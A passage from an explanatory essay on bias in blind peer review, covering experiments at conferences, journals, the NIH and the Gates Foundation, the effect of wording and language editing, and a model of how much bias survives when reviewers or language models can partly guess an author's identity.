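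These figures depend on how well the blind scores measure quality, and the blind reviewers agreed with each other only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that this can create the appearance of bias where there is none. Suppose that papers from top universities really are better, by an amount c, and that reviewers judge them fairly. The blind score is a noisy measure of quality, so a paper's origin still carries some information about how good it is. In a simple linear version of the problem, the best estimate of a paper's quality is

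λ × (blind score) + (1 − λ) × c × w

Here w is 1 for a paper from a top university and 0 for any other, the blind score is measured relative to the average for papers with w = 0, and λ is the share of the variation in blind scores that reflects real quality. The second term looks just like a bonus for the university, even though no reviewer has given one. With a correlation of 0.38 between reviewers, λ is about 0.55 for the average of two scores, so about 45% of any real difference in quality between the two groups would show up as bias.

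In simulations without any bias, Stelmakh and colleagues found that the WSDM test could raise a false alarm half the time or more, although its designers had set it to do so at most 5% of the time. The simulated reviewers agreed with each other more than WSDM's reviewers did. The test can also fail if the relation between quality and acceptance does not have the shape it assumes, or if it treats several reviews by one person as independent.

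Two further objections concern the experiment's design, so a better statistical test would not remove them. If lenient reviewers are the ones who bid for papers by famous authors, those papers would get kinder reviews in the group that saw names, even if no reviewer favoured anyone. Software that matches papers to reviewers with similar interests can also pair them differently in the two groups. Stelmakh and colleagues recommend hiding names from all reviewers during bidding, and using a test that looks only at pairs of reviewers who disagreed about a paper. If there is no bias, the reviewer who saw the names should be the more favourable of the two equally often for famous and unknown authors.

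They say they are not trying to prove or disprove the WSDM biases. By the linear formula, noise could explain the whole university effect only if papers from top universities were better by about 0.6 standard deviations of the blind score. That would be a big difference in quality, so noise alone probably explains only part of the effect. Cosyne's results avoid most of these problems, because its reviewers did not bid and Uchida compared average scores for the same papers without having to estimate their quality.

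Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) used a more direct method in *Nobel and novice*, changing only the name on a finance paper. Two members of the team had written the paper together, Vernon Smith, who has a Nobel prize in economics, and his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua. The team submitted it to a journal, which sent it to hundreds of reviewers with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name.

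| Author shown | Share of reviewers recommending rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

Differences in quality can't explain these figures, because everyone judged the same paper. The comparison with the anonymous version also suggests that Smith's name helped the paper and Inoua's hurt it.

Researchers were keener to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, so those who accepted might have been admirers, the same kind of problem as with WSDM's bidding. According to *Pandora's Box*, a later account of the experiment, the team dealt with this by sending some invitations without any name. They then randomly gave each person who accepted these invitations one of the three versions.

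Still, this was one paper, and few authors are as famous as a Nobel laureate, so we can't use the 42-point difference between Smith and Inoua to estimate what an ordinary professor gains over an ordinary student. Reviewers also had some reason to expect a more reliable paper from Smith, so we can't tell from the result whether they were prejudiced or making a reasonable inference. Either way, the result shows that what reviewers infer from an author's name can decide the outcome for the same paper.

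Tomkins and colleagues summarize a similar test from 2016, in which an orthopaedics journal sent out an invented manuscript attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 reviewers who completed a review, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable than those who did not.

Evidence from ICLR, a conference that switched to double-blind review in 2018, is consistent with the experiments. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) covers 5,027 papers submitted to the conference. The scores of the most prestigious authors fell significantly after the switch. But ICLR didn't randomly assign papers to the old or new system, and the field was changing quickly, so this would be weak evidence without the experiments.

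Authors at the most prestigious institutions may keep some of their advantage under blinding. At Cosyne, blinding hurt authors from institutions ranked 6th to 20th the most, rather than those from the top five, though Uchida could not rule out chance. The economist Rebecca Blank found a similar pattern in an experiment at the *American Economic Review* in the late 1980s, where blinding hurt authors at near-top institutions more than those at the very top or the bottom. Work from the very top may be good enough to do well anyway, or reviewers may recognize it. Blank's blinded referees correctly identified the author 46% of the time.

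### Authors' countries

Fox and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of the journal trials at *Functional Ecology* from 2019 to 2022 and reported it in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*. They randomly assigned all 3,739 research papers submitted to the journal to single-blind or double-blind review, and editors sent 1,432 of them out to reviewers. Every author had to submit an anonymized manuscript, and the journal then added a title page with the authors' details to the half assigned to single-blind review.

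When reviewers could see authors' names, they rated papers higher if the first author came from a richer country or one where people speak better English, and editors more often invited revisions of those papers. Anonymizing the papers reduced this advantage. Charles Fox, who led the trial, told STM Publishing News that authors from such countries "receive significant benefits to being identified to reviewers" (*Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias*). The Bookseller reported that the society would move to anonymous review as a result.

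For an author like Kovač, blinding would remove the cue that a foreign name and address give, but not the effect of clumsy English.

Unlike at Cosyne and WSDM, each paper in the trial went through only one kind of review, so the researchers compared different papers. With so many submissions assigned at random, the two sets should be of nearly equal quality, but the comparison needs large numbers to detect a small effect. The trial has the advantage of covering editors' decisions as well as reviewers' scores, whereas WSDM's experiment ended before any decisions were made.

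Single-blind review of abstracts for a medical conference favoured prestigious institutions in the United States and other English-speaking countries, according to a comparison cited in a 2025 overview, *The present and future of peer review*.

### Race and reputation in grant applications

Grant reviewers have more reason than journal reviewers to care who the applicant is. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tells its reviewers to assess the investigators and the research environment as well as the plan. After a 2011 study reported that Black scientists were much less likely than White scientists to win NIH grants, the agency tested whether hiding applicants' identities would change the scores.

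*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) used 1,200 real grant applications from 2014 and 2015. These included 400 led by Black scientists, 400 from White scientists that matched them on original score and on features such as field, career stage and the institution's funding, and a random sample of 400 from White scientists. Staff spent two to eight hours removing names, institutions and other identifying details from each application, and colleagues spent another two to four hours checking it. Three new reviewers scored the original version of each application and three others scored the redacted one, on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

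| Applicants | Original version | Redacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random sample | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction cut the gap between Black and matched White applicants by about half, from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, by making White applicants' scores worse while Black applicants' scores stayed almost the same. The change was not statistically significant in the preregistered test (p = 0.17), but it was significant in a second analysis that used the random sample of White applicants.

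Nakamura and colleagues put more weight on the similar pattern in the two comparisons than on the difference in significance. The pattern is suggestive, but both comparisons use the same 400 applications from Black scientists, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Reviewers correctly named the applicant or the research group in 21.6% of the reviews of redacted applications. In the random sample, they identified white scientists more often than Black scientists (26.6% against 18.9%). The main result hardly changed when the researchers excluded all reviews with a correct identification. As at Cosyne, correct guesses don't seem to have masked a large effect of blinding.

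With redaction, the share of reviewers who thought a Black applicant was Black fell from 58% to 28%, but Black applicants' scores did not improve. White applicants' scores got worse, although reviewers took them to be White about as often as before. Reactions to race alone would hardly produce this pattern, so the halving of the gap does not mean that half of it was racial prejudice. Applicants' reputations and institutions are more likely causes, since both tend to favour White scientists and redaction hides both.

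The remaining gap is also poor evidence of bias. The matched applications originally had equal scores, but the researchers had picked those from White applicants out of a pool of about 26,000 that scored better on average. Some of these had probably matched only because their first reviewers were unusually harsh, so a second set of reviewers would probably score them higher.

Redaction hurt White applicants, perhaps because it removed the credit reviewers gave well-known scientists for their reputation. It may also have weakened the applications themselves. A leading user of a technique might have left out the details, expecting reviewers to recognize the name and assume competence. Without the name, the same paragraph would seem to lack detail. If that was the cause, the effect would disappear once applicants learned to write for blind review.

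The NIH experiment can't separate these explanations, because staff edited only one of the two versions. Cosyne and *Functional Ecology* had a better design, because authors wrote anonymized texts from the start and both groups of reviewers read them. Senior applicants at Cosyne still scored lower when their names were hidden, and gaps in the text can hardly explain this, since the other reviewers had the same text. This makes reputation a plausible explanation for the NIH result too, though editing could do more damage to a 12-page research plan than to a two-page summary.

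### Gender

Many supporters of blind review hoped above all that it would help women, but the experiments offer the least support for this. At *Functional Ecology*, anonymizing papers did not change the differences between men and women in reviewers' ratings or editors' decisions. At Cosyne, the gender gap narrowed among applicants and widened slightly among lab heads, but neither change was significant. At WSDM, having a woman among the authors multiplied the odds of a positive review by 0.78, which was not significant either.

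Pleskac and colleagues found that male first authors got slightly higher ratings under both single-blind and double-blind review, and their advantage was larger under double-blind. But submissions with a higher proportion of men among the coauthors did worse under double-blind review than under single-blind. It's hard to think of one bias that would produce both results, and some of this may be noise.

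Small experiments can easily miss a gender effect. The WSDM estimate is compatible with odds from about 45% lower to about 10% higher for papers with a female author. Counting any paper with a woman among its authors also dilutes the comparison, since 44% of papers met that criterion. At Cosyne, after Uchida adjusted for applicants' other characteristics, the estimated benefit of blinding for women was 0.26 points, with a standard error of 0.16. That is nearly as large as the benefit for students, but less certain because the applicants included half as many women as students.

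Tomkins and colleagues tried to get around this by pooling their result with earlier ones. All eleven estimates they collected pointed to a disadvantage for women, and together they were statistically significant. But several came from journals and conferences that had changed their rules, and those comparisons can mislead. The journal *Behavioral Ecology* began double-blind review in 2001 and then published more papers with female first authors. Other researchers later showed that similar journals that had not changed their rules also saw an increase. More women were entering the field, so the increase at *Behavioral Ecology* may have had nothing to do with blinding.

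## Can wording bias a reviewer who has no idea who wrote the text?

One Gates Foundation programme awards grants of $100,000 for innovative ideas in global health, and its reviewers never see who applied. Women still get lower scores than men. In *Is Blinded Review Enough*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019) traced more than half of the gap to the words in the proposals.

The study covered 6,794 proposals that researchers at American universities and non-profits submitted between 2008 and 2017. About a third of the applicants were women, judging by their names. The 132 reviewers came from many fields, and some worked in business or government. In each round, a reviewer read about a hundred proposals alone and could give one a gold rating and up to five a silver. The rest got no rating, whether the reviewer thought them decent or hopeless.

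Women's proposals were about 15% less likely than men's to get a silver rating and 20% less likely to get a gold. Only about 6% of reviews gave either rating, so the absolute gap was about one percentage point. Reviewers from other fields, with a hundred proposals to read, would seldom have recognized an applicant, though Kolev and colleagues didn't ask them to guess who the applicants were.

The obvious explanations accounted for little of the gap. Women didn't choose topics that reviewers valued less. They had shorter careers and fewer publications, but the gap hardly changed when the researchers allowed for this. Women were also less likely to apply again after a rejection, and repeat applicants scored better, but that explained only about 3% of the gap.

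### Broad and narrow words

Kolev and colleagues then took the 500 most frequent words in the proposals' titles and descriptions, leaving out words such as "and" and "not". They divided the proposals into ten topic areas, such as malaria and HIV, and calculated how often each word appeared in each area. For a word w, the measure is

spread(w) = standard deviation, across the ten topics, of log(use rate of w in the topic)

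A word that is about equally common in every topic has a small spread. The half of the words with the smallest spreads are "broad", and the rest are "narrow". "Control", "detection" and "bacteria" are broad, while "contraceptive", "mosquito" and "brain" are narrow.

Women used about 1.4% fewer broad words than men and 2.4% more narrow ones. The average proposal contained only about 11 different frequent words, so these differences amount to a fraction of a word per proposal. Which words they used mattered more. The researchers estimated how the presence of each word was related to reviewers' scores in men's proposals alone, then used those estimates to predict a score for every proposal. Including women's proposals in the estimates could have made a word look harmful only because women used it often and scored low for some other reason.

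The gender gap in the study was 0.16 in log-odds, so women's odds of a higher rating were about 15% lower than men's. Women's narrow words predicted scores 0.155 standard deviations below men's, and each standard deviation corresponded to about 0.58 in log-odds. Multiplying the two gives 0.09, a little over half of the gap. The same calculation for broad words adds about 0.02. When the researchers put both predictions into their regression, the gap fell to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant.

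The abstract's claim that the gap is "fully mediated" by the text is too strong, because the margin of error around the remaining 0.05 includes the original 0.16.

It's also doubtful how much of this is wording in the ordinary sense. Among the HIV proposals, "latent" and "eliminate" were associated with high scores and "microbicide" with low ones. But a plan to clear dormant virus from the body and a plan for a product that blocks infection are different projects. Controlling for ten topic areas doesn't separate them, because both count as HIV. When the researchers controlled for features closer to pure style, such as reading difficulty and the proportions of nouns and verbs, the gap barely changed. Reviewers may have preferred the men's approaches rather than their prose.

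The gap came from the male reviewers, while the 20 or so women on the panels showed no such preference. Once the researchers allowed for word choice, female reviewers favoured women's proposals. They may have liked something the word counts didn't measure, or some reviewers may have guessed an applicant's sex from the subject, but 20 reviewers are too few to be sure.

### Did the favoured words mark better research?

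This gap could still be fair. Men may have sent in better proposals, and good proposals may tend to contain certain words. The words would then explain the gap without any reviewer having made a mistake. To test whether reviewers were rewarding something worthless, Kolev and colleagues looked at what the applicants did next.

Among 500 funded proposals, those with more favourable broad words did not lead to better results, and on some measures they led to worse ones. An increase of one standard deviation in the broad-word prediction was associated with about 12% fewer articles in top journals and 20% fewer NIH grants, after the researchers controlled for the proposal's score and the applicant's earlier record. They concluded that reviewers may be too ready to believe broad claims. Kolev told *Science* magazine that such words may sway reviewers, according to SMU's *Is blinded review enough*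 (2019).

The worse results are better evidence of wording bias than the neutral ones. If reviewers gave each word exactly the credit it deserved, their scores would already account for what the wording indicated about quality, and the words would not predict any further difference between proposals with equal scores. We'd therefore expect a neutral result from good reviewers. If proposals with the favoured words do worse than others with the same score, reviewers probably gave those words too much credit.

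But that evidence is mostly about broad words, and narrow words produced most of the gender gap. The narrow-word prediction was unrelated to nearly all the later outcomes, so reviewers may have weighed those words about right. Later publications and grants also measure the applicant's career, which may have little to do with whether one risky idea was good. And funded women went on to do about as well as funded men. If reviewers had held women to a much higher standard, the funded women should have done clearly better.

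The study shows convincingly that blinding didn't remove the gap, and that the gap was associated with differences in the text. It provides weaker evidence that the gap was unfair.

The effect of particular words also seems to depend on the funder. *Gender Differences in Scientific Communication and Their Impact on Grant Funding Decisions* (2020), by the same researchers, compared proposals to the Gates Foundation and the NIH from a common pool of American academics. Men's and women's proposals differed in similar ways at both funders, but different features helped at each. *Do men and women pitch science* (2025), a post on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, reports that women used more concrete language than men, which improved the odds of funding at Gates. Women's proposals also covered a wider range of medical subjects, but at the NIH a narrower range helped.

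We can estimate how much style contributes to a gender gap by multiplying the gender difference in style by the effect of style, as with the scores above. The researchers held gender constant when they tested that effect, but the objection in the post that they therefore couldn't tell whether style explains a gap goes too far. The significant differences in style were only 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations. To produce a gap of 0.16 in log-odds, a feature that differs by 0.08 would have to multiply the odds of success about sevenfold for each standard deviation, which is unlikely for any single habit of style.

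### Changing the name or changing the words

Kolev and colleagues compared different proposals by different people, so they couldn't fully separate the effects of wording from those of content. An experimenter can do this by changing one while keeping the other the same.

Huber and colleagues changed only the name on their finance paper. *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing* (Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali, 2020) describes the most famous test of this kind, in which researchers sent American employers the same résumés under names such as Emily and Greg or Lakisha and Jamal. Employers called back the applicants with Black-sounding names less often. The names may have suggested social class as well as race. This test would not have detected any bias at the Gates Foundation, because reviewers there saw no names.

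The other test is to change the wording but keep the research the same. If the scores differ, the cause must be the wording or something the reviewer inferred from it. Some of the gaps that remained under blind review at Cosyne might come from wording, but Uchida had no rewritten submissions to check this.

Politzer-Ahles and colleagues ran this second test on English that doesn't follow the usual academic standard. They made two versions of four real abstracts about speech and language research, keeping the scientific content the same. For example, one version has "the development of tone in bilingual children", and the altered one has "development of the tone in bilingual child". They kept the altered versions easy to understand so that any drop in ratings wouldn't just reflect confusion. They asked scholars to rate each abstract's scientific quality as if for a conference, and told them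 nothing about the authors' native languages.

The non-standard versions tended to get lower ratings, but the result was statistically inconclusive. Of the 96 people who received a working survey, 43 rated no abstracts and only 37 rated all four. The researchers had also made the English worse than that of most non-native scholars they knew, so even a clear result would have overstated how much non-standard English usually lowers ratings.

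Feld, Lines and Ross got clearer results in *Writing Matters* (2023), an experiment with whole economics papers. They collected 30 papers from 22 PhD students in New Zealand (*Sex, Drugs and Economics*, 2022) and had professional editors improve the language. Thirty economists each judged five papers in the original version and five others in the edited version.

The blog Marginal Revolution, in *Writing Matters* (2022), quotes the main results from an early version:

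| Who judged | What they judged | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|
| Writing experts | Quality of the writing | 0.6 standard deviations better |
| Economists | Overall quality of the paper | 0.2 standard deviations better |
| Economists | Whether to accept it for a conference | 8.4 percentage points more likely |
| Economists | Whether a good economics journal would publish it | 4.1 percentage points more likely |

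The effects were especially large for papers that were badly written before editing. Lines and Ross run a plain-language consultancy, so they had an interest in finding that editing works, but the random design limits how much that interest could have biased the results. The editors knew no economics, as the blog Pluralistic points out, so they were unlikely to have improved the arguments by accident.

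This experiment didn't compare groups of authors, but we can use it to estimate the effect of an ordinary difference in writing between groups. If the economists' marks moved by about a third as much as the quality of the writing, a group whose writing was 0.3 standard deviations worse would get overall marks about 0.1 standard deviations lower, even if its research was equally good. This assumes that small differences in writing affect marks in the same proportion as large ones.

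### Guesses about the kind of author

A reviewer who doesn't know who wrote a paper may still guess the author's language background from the wording. In *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (2025), computer science reviewers said they associated certain features of writing with certain language backgrounds, and those backgrounds with better or worse science. The American Society for Microbiology's overview *Linguistic Bias and the Science Lost in Translation* cites studies in which even subtle changes to the English led reviewers to assume the authors were non-native speakers and rate their work lower.

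Rewriting a text therefore tests reviewers' reactions to both the prose and the sort of author it suggests. An experimenter could separate the two by telling some reviewers of the clumsy version that its author grew up speaking English, and telling others that its author did not. If both groups penalized the text equally, the penalty would come from the prose itself.

Language editing might not remove the cue either, because a researcher who corrects their grammar with a chatbot may introduce a new one. The computer science reviewers said they now treat ChatGPT's style as a sign of an author's background, and authors described having to remove such signs.

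### Isn't clear writing part of merit?

Some of the economists' preference for edited papers was surely reasonable. The writing experts found it easier to pick out the key message in those versions, and a conference has good reason to want papers its audience can follow. *Journal editors and reviewers need to evaluate papers on scientific merit*, an article from the publisher Elsevier, argues that good research must be understandable to international readers to have the impact it should, but also warns that a flair for writing can hide poor research.

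A reviewer should take off marks for wording only if it leaves readers unsure what the text means. Suppose Marta Kovač writes, "We removed sensor with high error." She could mean one faulty sensor or every sensor that had large errors. Nobody could repeat the analysis without knowing which, so the reviewer is right to mark down the method until she explains. But if she writes, "The pressure drop indicate a leak," everybody understands her, and the method should lose no marks.

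How much wording should count also depends on what the score is for. A journal can accept a sound paper and ask for language editing before publication, so clumsy but intelligible English is a poor reason to reject one. A funder pays for research, and few people besides the reviewers will read the proposal, so polished prose is useful to the funder only if it helps predict good work.

Wording might be a sign of research quality, since people who write carelessly may also measure carelessly. But reviewers would need evidence that the features they reward go with better research, and at the Gates Foundation they seem to have rewarded the wrong ones. Proposals that were harder to read, by standard formulas based on features such as sentence length, led to slightly more articles in top journals, about 3% more for each school grade of difficulty, but reviewers did not favor them. Kovač leaves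 out words like "the" because she is writing in her third language, so the omissions are poor evidence of how carefully she reads a pressure gauge.

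## How much bias survives when the source can be partly guessed?

Blinded reviewers often have some idea who wrote a paper without being sure. A small model can show how much bias remains in such cases. The model is an illustration, not a published result, and it covers only the bias that comes from beliefs about the source. Any penalty for the wording itself would add to that bias.

Suppose a conference receives equally good papers from famous laboratories and from small colleges like Marta Kovač's. Reviewers give a paper 5 out of 10 when they are sure it comes from a small college and 7 when they are sure it comes from a famous laboratory, so the famous laboratories get a bonus, b, of 2 points. When reviewers see the names, papers from famous laboratories therefore score b points higher on average than papers from small colleges.

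Without names, a reviewer can only form a belief p, the probability that the paper comes from a famous laboratory. Suppose the reviewer adds that fraction of the bonus, so that the score is 5 + 2p. A reviewer who thinks the two sources equally likely gives a 6. The gap is then

gap = b × (average p for famous laboratories' papers − average p for the others)

The simplest assumption about these beliefs is that they are calibrated. For example, of all the papers that reviewers think are 70% likely to come from a famous laboratory, 70% do. Let π be the share of all papers that come from famous laboratories. If the beliefs are calibrated, the average of p over all papers is π.

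A paper with belief p also has a probability p of coming from a famous laboratory. So the average belief about famous laboratories' papers is E[p × p]/π, where E means the average over all papers. For the others it is E[p × (1 − p)]/(1 − π), which equals (π − E[p²])/(1 − π). Subtracting the second from the first gives

E[p²]/π − (π − E[p²])/(1 − π) = (E[p²] − π²) / (π(1 − π))

Because the average of p is π, the top of the last fraction is the variance of p, which measures how widely beliefs spread around their average. So

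gap without labels = b × Var(p) / (π(1 − π))

If the text gives no clue, every p equals π, so the variance of p is zero and no bias survives. If reviewers always know the source, p is always 0 or 1, so the variance is π(1 − π) and the whole bonus survives. In between, the fraction of the bonus that survives equals the share of the variation in sources that the clues explain.

### When some reviewers know and the rest have no idea

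Suppose that reviewers identify the source in a fraction q of cases, equally often for both groups, and learn nothing about it in the rest. In the identified cases, p is 1 for a famous laboratory and 0 for a small college. In the others, p stays at π. The variance of p is therefore q × π(1 − π). The π(1 − π) cancels, and the gap is q × b.

About a fifth of the bias would survive at PLDI's identification rate of 19%. Teammates at Google named the right author in 77% of reviews, so more than three quarters of the bias would survive among them.

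An identification rate leaves out vague impressions. A reviewer might not know which laboratory wrote a paper but be fairly sure that only a rich one could have afforded the equipment. Suppose reviewers identify the source of 19% of papers outright. For the rest, they guess correctly 70% of the time whether the paper came from a famous laboratory or a small college, and the two are equally common. Counting these guesses raises the share of bias that survives blinding from 19% to about 32%. If reviewers' beliefs are calibrated and they recognize both groups equally often, the surviving share is at least the identification rate.

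When bias survives blinding, an experimenter can test whether recognition causes it by removing the clues that make recognition possible. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) describes such a test on language models choosing between partners from their own group and another. The models still favoured their own group when the group labels were hidden, but they could see the partners' names and remembered which group each partner belonged to. When the experimenters gave the same partners new random names, the favouritism fell to about zero for every model in both tasks. Nearly all the bias that survived hiding the labels therefore came from recognising individual partners. Peer reviewers are harder to test this way, because an experimenter can't replace the topic and data that might identify Kovač's paper.

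### Weak clues and firm guesses

Now suppose that no reviewer knows the source for certain, the two sources are equally common, and clues in the text point to the right one with probability a. A calibrated reviewer then has p = a when the clues point to a famous laboratory and p = 1 − a when they point to a small college. Both beliefs lie a − ½ from the average of ½, so the variance is (a − ½)². Dividing by π(1 − π) = ¼ gives a surviving share of (2a − 1)².

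Some reviewers treat their best guess about who wrote the paper as fact instead of hedging like this. Famous laboratories' papers then get the full bonus with probability a, and small colleges' papers get it with probability 1 − a. The surviving share of the bias is the difference, 2a − 1.

| Accuracy of the clues | Bias surviving if the reviewer acts on the probability | Bias surviving if the reviewer acts on a firm guess | Remaining gap, out of 2 points |
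|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4% | 20% | 0.08 or 0.40 |
| 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 or 1.00 |
| 98% | 92% | 96% | 1.84 or 1.92 |

If the clues are right 75% of the time, a reviewer who allows for their being wrong gives Kovač's paper 5.5 when they point to a small college and 6.5 when they wrongly point to a famous laboratory. The paper averages 5.75, while an equally good paper from a famous laboratory averages 6.25. A reviewer who treats each guess as certain gives 5 or 7 instead, so Kovač's paper averages 5.5 and the famous laboratory's averages 6.5.

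Weak clues cause little bias in hedgers because the clues are often wrong and hedgers give them less weight. Only the first of these protects firm guessers. When the clues are right 98% of the time, hedgers have little doubt left, so the two kinds of reviewer behave almost the same.

Forcing a choice between two papers can make a hedger act like a firm guesser. Suppose a hedger whose clues are 60% accurate must pick the better of two equally good papers, one from the famous laboratory and one from the college. The hedger picks whichever looks more like the laboratory's work, and tosses a coin if they look alike. The laboratory wins 60% of the time and the college 40%, so a fifth of the bias survives, as with firm guesses. If the hedger had scored the papers instead, their marks would have been almost the same.

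Allowing ties can greatly change the results. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, had nine open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) assess 620 résumés that differed in clues to the applicant's ethnic or cultural background. When the models had to pick a winner, one group's selection rate appeared to be 0.39 times the other's. When they could declare a tie, most models did so at least 94% of the time. The forced choices also depended strongly on the résumés' order and content, so the 0.39 doesn't measure prejudice alone.

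In the same experiment, the models recovered the target group from résumés without names about 76% of the time on average, and always when the clues were strong, but their scores differed very little between groups. A reviewer can therefore infer the group without scoring it differently. If the bias b is close to zero, it hardly matters how much of it survives blinding.

### Correcting an experiment for leaks

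We can also use the model in reverse, to estimate how much names matter from an experiment whose blinding leaked. Let G₁ be the gap between two groups of authors when reviewers see names, and G₀ the gap under perfect blinding. If a share q of the blinded reviewers knew the source, the gap among blinded reviewers is q × G₁ + (1 − q) × G₀. The experiment then measures

G₁ − [q × G₁ + (1 − q) × G₀] = (1 − q) × (G₁ − G₀)

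So we divide the measured effect by 1 − q to get the effect of perfect blinding.

This assumes three things. The first is that blinded reviewers who knew the source gave the scores they would have given if they had seen the name. The second is that the other blinded reviewers had no idea who the source was. The third is that names affect scores as much, on average, in reviews where the reviewer recognized the author as in the rest.

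Cosyne reviewers correctly named the lab head in 15% of blind reviews, so we would divide the reductions in the gaps by 0.85. This increases the reduction in the student gap from 0.31 points to 0.36, and in the institution gap from 0.29 to 0.34. Uchida instead dropped the reviews with a correct guess, and got reductions of 0.37 for students and 0.26 for institutions.

The two methods agree for students, but partly by luck, since knowing the lab head doesn't reveal whether a student submitted the paper. For institutions, where a correct guess does reveal the source, they point in opposite directions. The difference of 0.08 is small beside the standard error of 0.17, so it may be due to chance. But one of the assumptions could also be wrong, or dropping the reviews with a correct guess could have made the comparison unfair, since those reviews aren't a random selection. Dividing keeps every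 review but relies on the assumptions.

If the first assumption is wrong, the correction could need to go in the opposite direction. Uchida points out that blinded reviewers who recognize an author may be kinder to some groups than they would otherwise be. For example, a reviewer who knows that the conference is trying to be fair to students might give a recognized student extra credit. The measured effect of blinding would then already be too large, and dividing it by 0.85 would inflate it further.

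The correction also multiplies the margin of error by the same factor as the estimate, so it can't make an inconclusive result conclusive. That factor would be more than four if reviewers identified authors as often as teammates at Google did.

*Uncovering Latent Biases in Text* (2020) defines bias as the disparity between groups under single-blind review minus the disparity under double-blind review. If a fifth of double-blind reviewers know the author and react as they would to a printed name, this difference captures only four fifths of the reaction. An organizer deciding whether to introduce blind review should use this uncorrected figure, because reviewers will go on recognizing authors. Someone who wants to know how strongly reviewers react to names should use a figure corrected for that recognition. The study estimates bias from different years of a conference, so it has to assume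 what the disparity would have been if the double-blind year had been single-blind.

### Wrong guesses can reward imitators

Wrong guesses may consistently benefit one group, such as authors who write like famous ones. The discussion so far has assumed that wrong guesses only blur the difference between two groups.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name the company behind unlabelled texts. The three best models correctly identified the source of about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But they attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Anthropic's Claude. One likely reason is that the developers of Kimi and GLM trained them on Claude's outputs.

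Suppose a judge gives a bonus b to any text it thinks Claude wrote. Without labels, Claude's texts get about 0.98b on average, and Kimi K3's get at least 0.89b because the judge usually mistakes them for Claude's. Blinding therefore reduces the gap between the two from b to at most about 0.09b. A third model that is never mistaken for Claude gets no bonus, so its disadvantage against Claude is still about 0.98b. An experiment that compared only Claude with Kimi K3 would miss this remaining bias.

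A calibrated judge would allow for imitators and be less sure that a text in Claude's style came from Claude. Real evaluators can be overconfident or underconfident. If an evaluator's beliefs move k times as far from π as they should, the surviving bias is k times what the formula gives. In the extreme case, the evaluator treats a guess as certain, and k is 2 when the clues are right 75% of the time.

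Language models can be too confident or not confident enough when they guess who wrote a text. On texts by human authors, the best model that Desai and colleagues tested reported an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time. The weakest model reported the highest average confidence. The models had to name one person out of everyone who writes, so we can't use these figures in the two-source formula. We also don't know whether a judge's scores would vary with the confidence it reports.

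### Famous authors are easier to recognize

The rule that a fraction q of the bias survives assumes that reviewers recognize both groups equally often. Famous authors are usually easier to recognize, so the overall identification rate can be badly misleading about how much bias survives.

Suppose that one paper in five comes from a famous laboratory. Reviewers recognize half of these papers and never recognize a paper from a small college. The identification rate is only 10%. But when a calibrated reviewer fails to recognize a paper, that failure is itself a clue that the source isn't famous. Of every 100 papers, 90 go unrecognized and 10 of those come from famous laboratories, so the belief about each of them falls from 20% to 11%. In general, if reviewers recognize a fraction f of the famous laboratories' papers and none of the others, the surviving share is

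f(1 − π) / (1 − πf)

With f = 0.5 and π = 0.2, this is 44%, more than four times the identification rate. Under perfect blinding, Kovač's paper would get 5 + 2 × 0.2 = 5.4. When reviewers can recognize some papers, it gets 5.2, barely more than the 5 it would get with the author's name on it, while a recognized paper of equal merit gets 7. The famous laboratories' unrecognized papers also get 5.2, so blinding lowers their scores by 1.8 points but doesn't affect the scores of the recognized ones.

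If reviewers recognized every famous laboratory's paper, f would be 1 and the whole bias would survive. They could identify the small colleges' papers by elimination, since any paper they didn't recognize would have to come from one.

At Cosyne, human reviewers correctly named the lab head about 4 percentage points less often when the applicant came from a lower-ranked institution, a difference that could be chance. Language models can show a much larger gap between well-known and obscure authors. When Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 new short stories and novel excerpts, it named every author who had more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of those with no profile there. If a judge favoured well-known writers and recognized them this reliably, removing the names would eliminate almost none of its bias.

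Anyone who runs a blinded process should therefore report identification rates separately for the groups they are worried about, because an overall average may look reassuring even when blinding has done little for unknown authors.

### When the name carries true information

Another assumption in the model was that the papers were equally good. Suppose instead that papers from famous laboratories are better by c points on average, in ways that the text doesn't show. For example, their experiments might hold up more often when others repeat them. Part of the bonus would then be deserved.

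If reviewers see names, the gap in scores equals the bonus, b, when it should equal the true difference, c, so the error is b − c. If they have no idea of the source, the gap is zero and the error is c. Hiding names makes scores more accurate only if b is more than twice c. With a bonus of 2 points, blinding improves accuracy if the true difference is 0.5 and reduces it if the true difference is 1.5.

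Partial guessing falls between these two cases. If beliefs are calibrated and a share s of the bonus survives, the average squared error due to the source is proportional to

c² + s × b(b − 2c)

A leak therefore reduces accuracy when reviewers exaggerate the true difference by more than a factor of two, and improves accuracy when they exaggerate it by less. This applies to accuracy, not fairness.

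In the experiments at Cosyne and the psychology conference, blind and named scores predicted later success about equally well, so there is little sign that names add useful information. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* concludes that reviewers' preferences about authors didn't rest on well-calibrated beliefs. It also mentions that blinded reviewers are less able to consider whether an author comes from an under-represented group, a drawback the model leaves out. We'd expect roughly equal predictive power if b were about twice c, but also if names changed scores too little for either experiment to detect a difference in accuracy. The second explanation seems more likely.

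### Borrowing Bang's index from clinical trials

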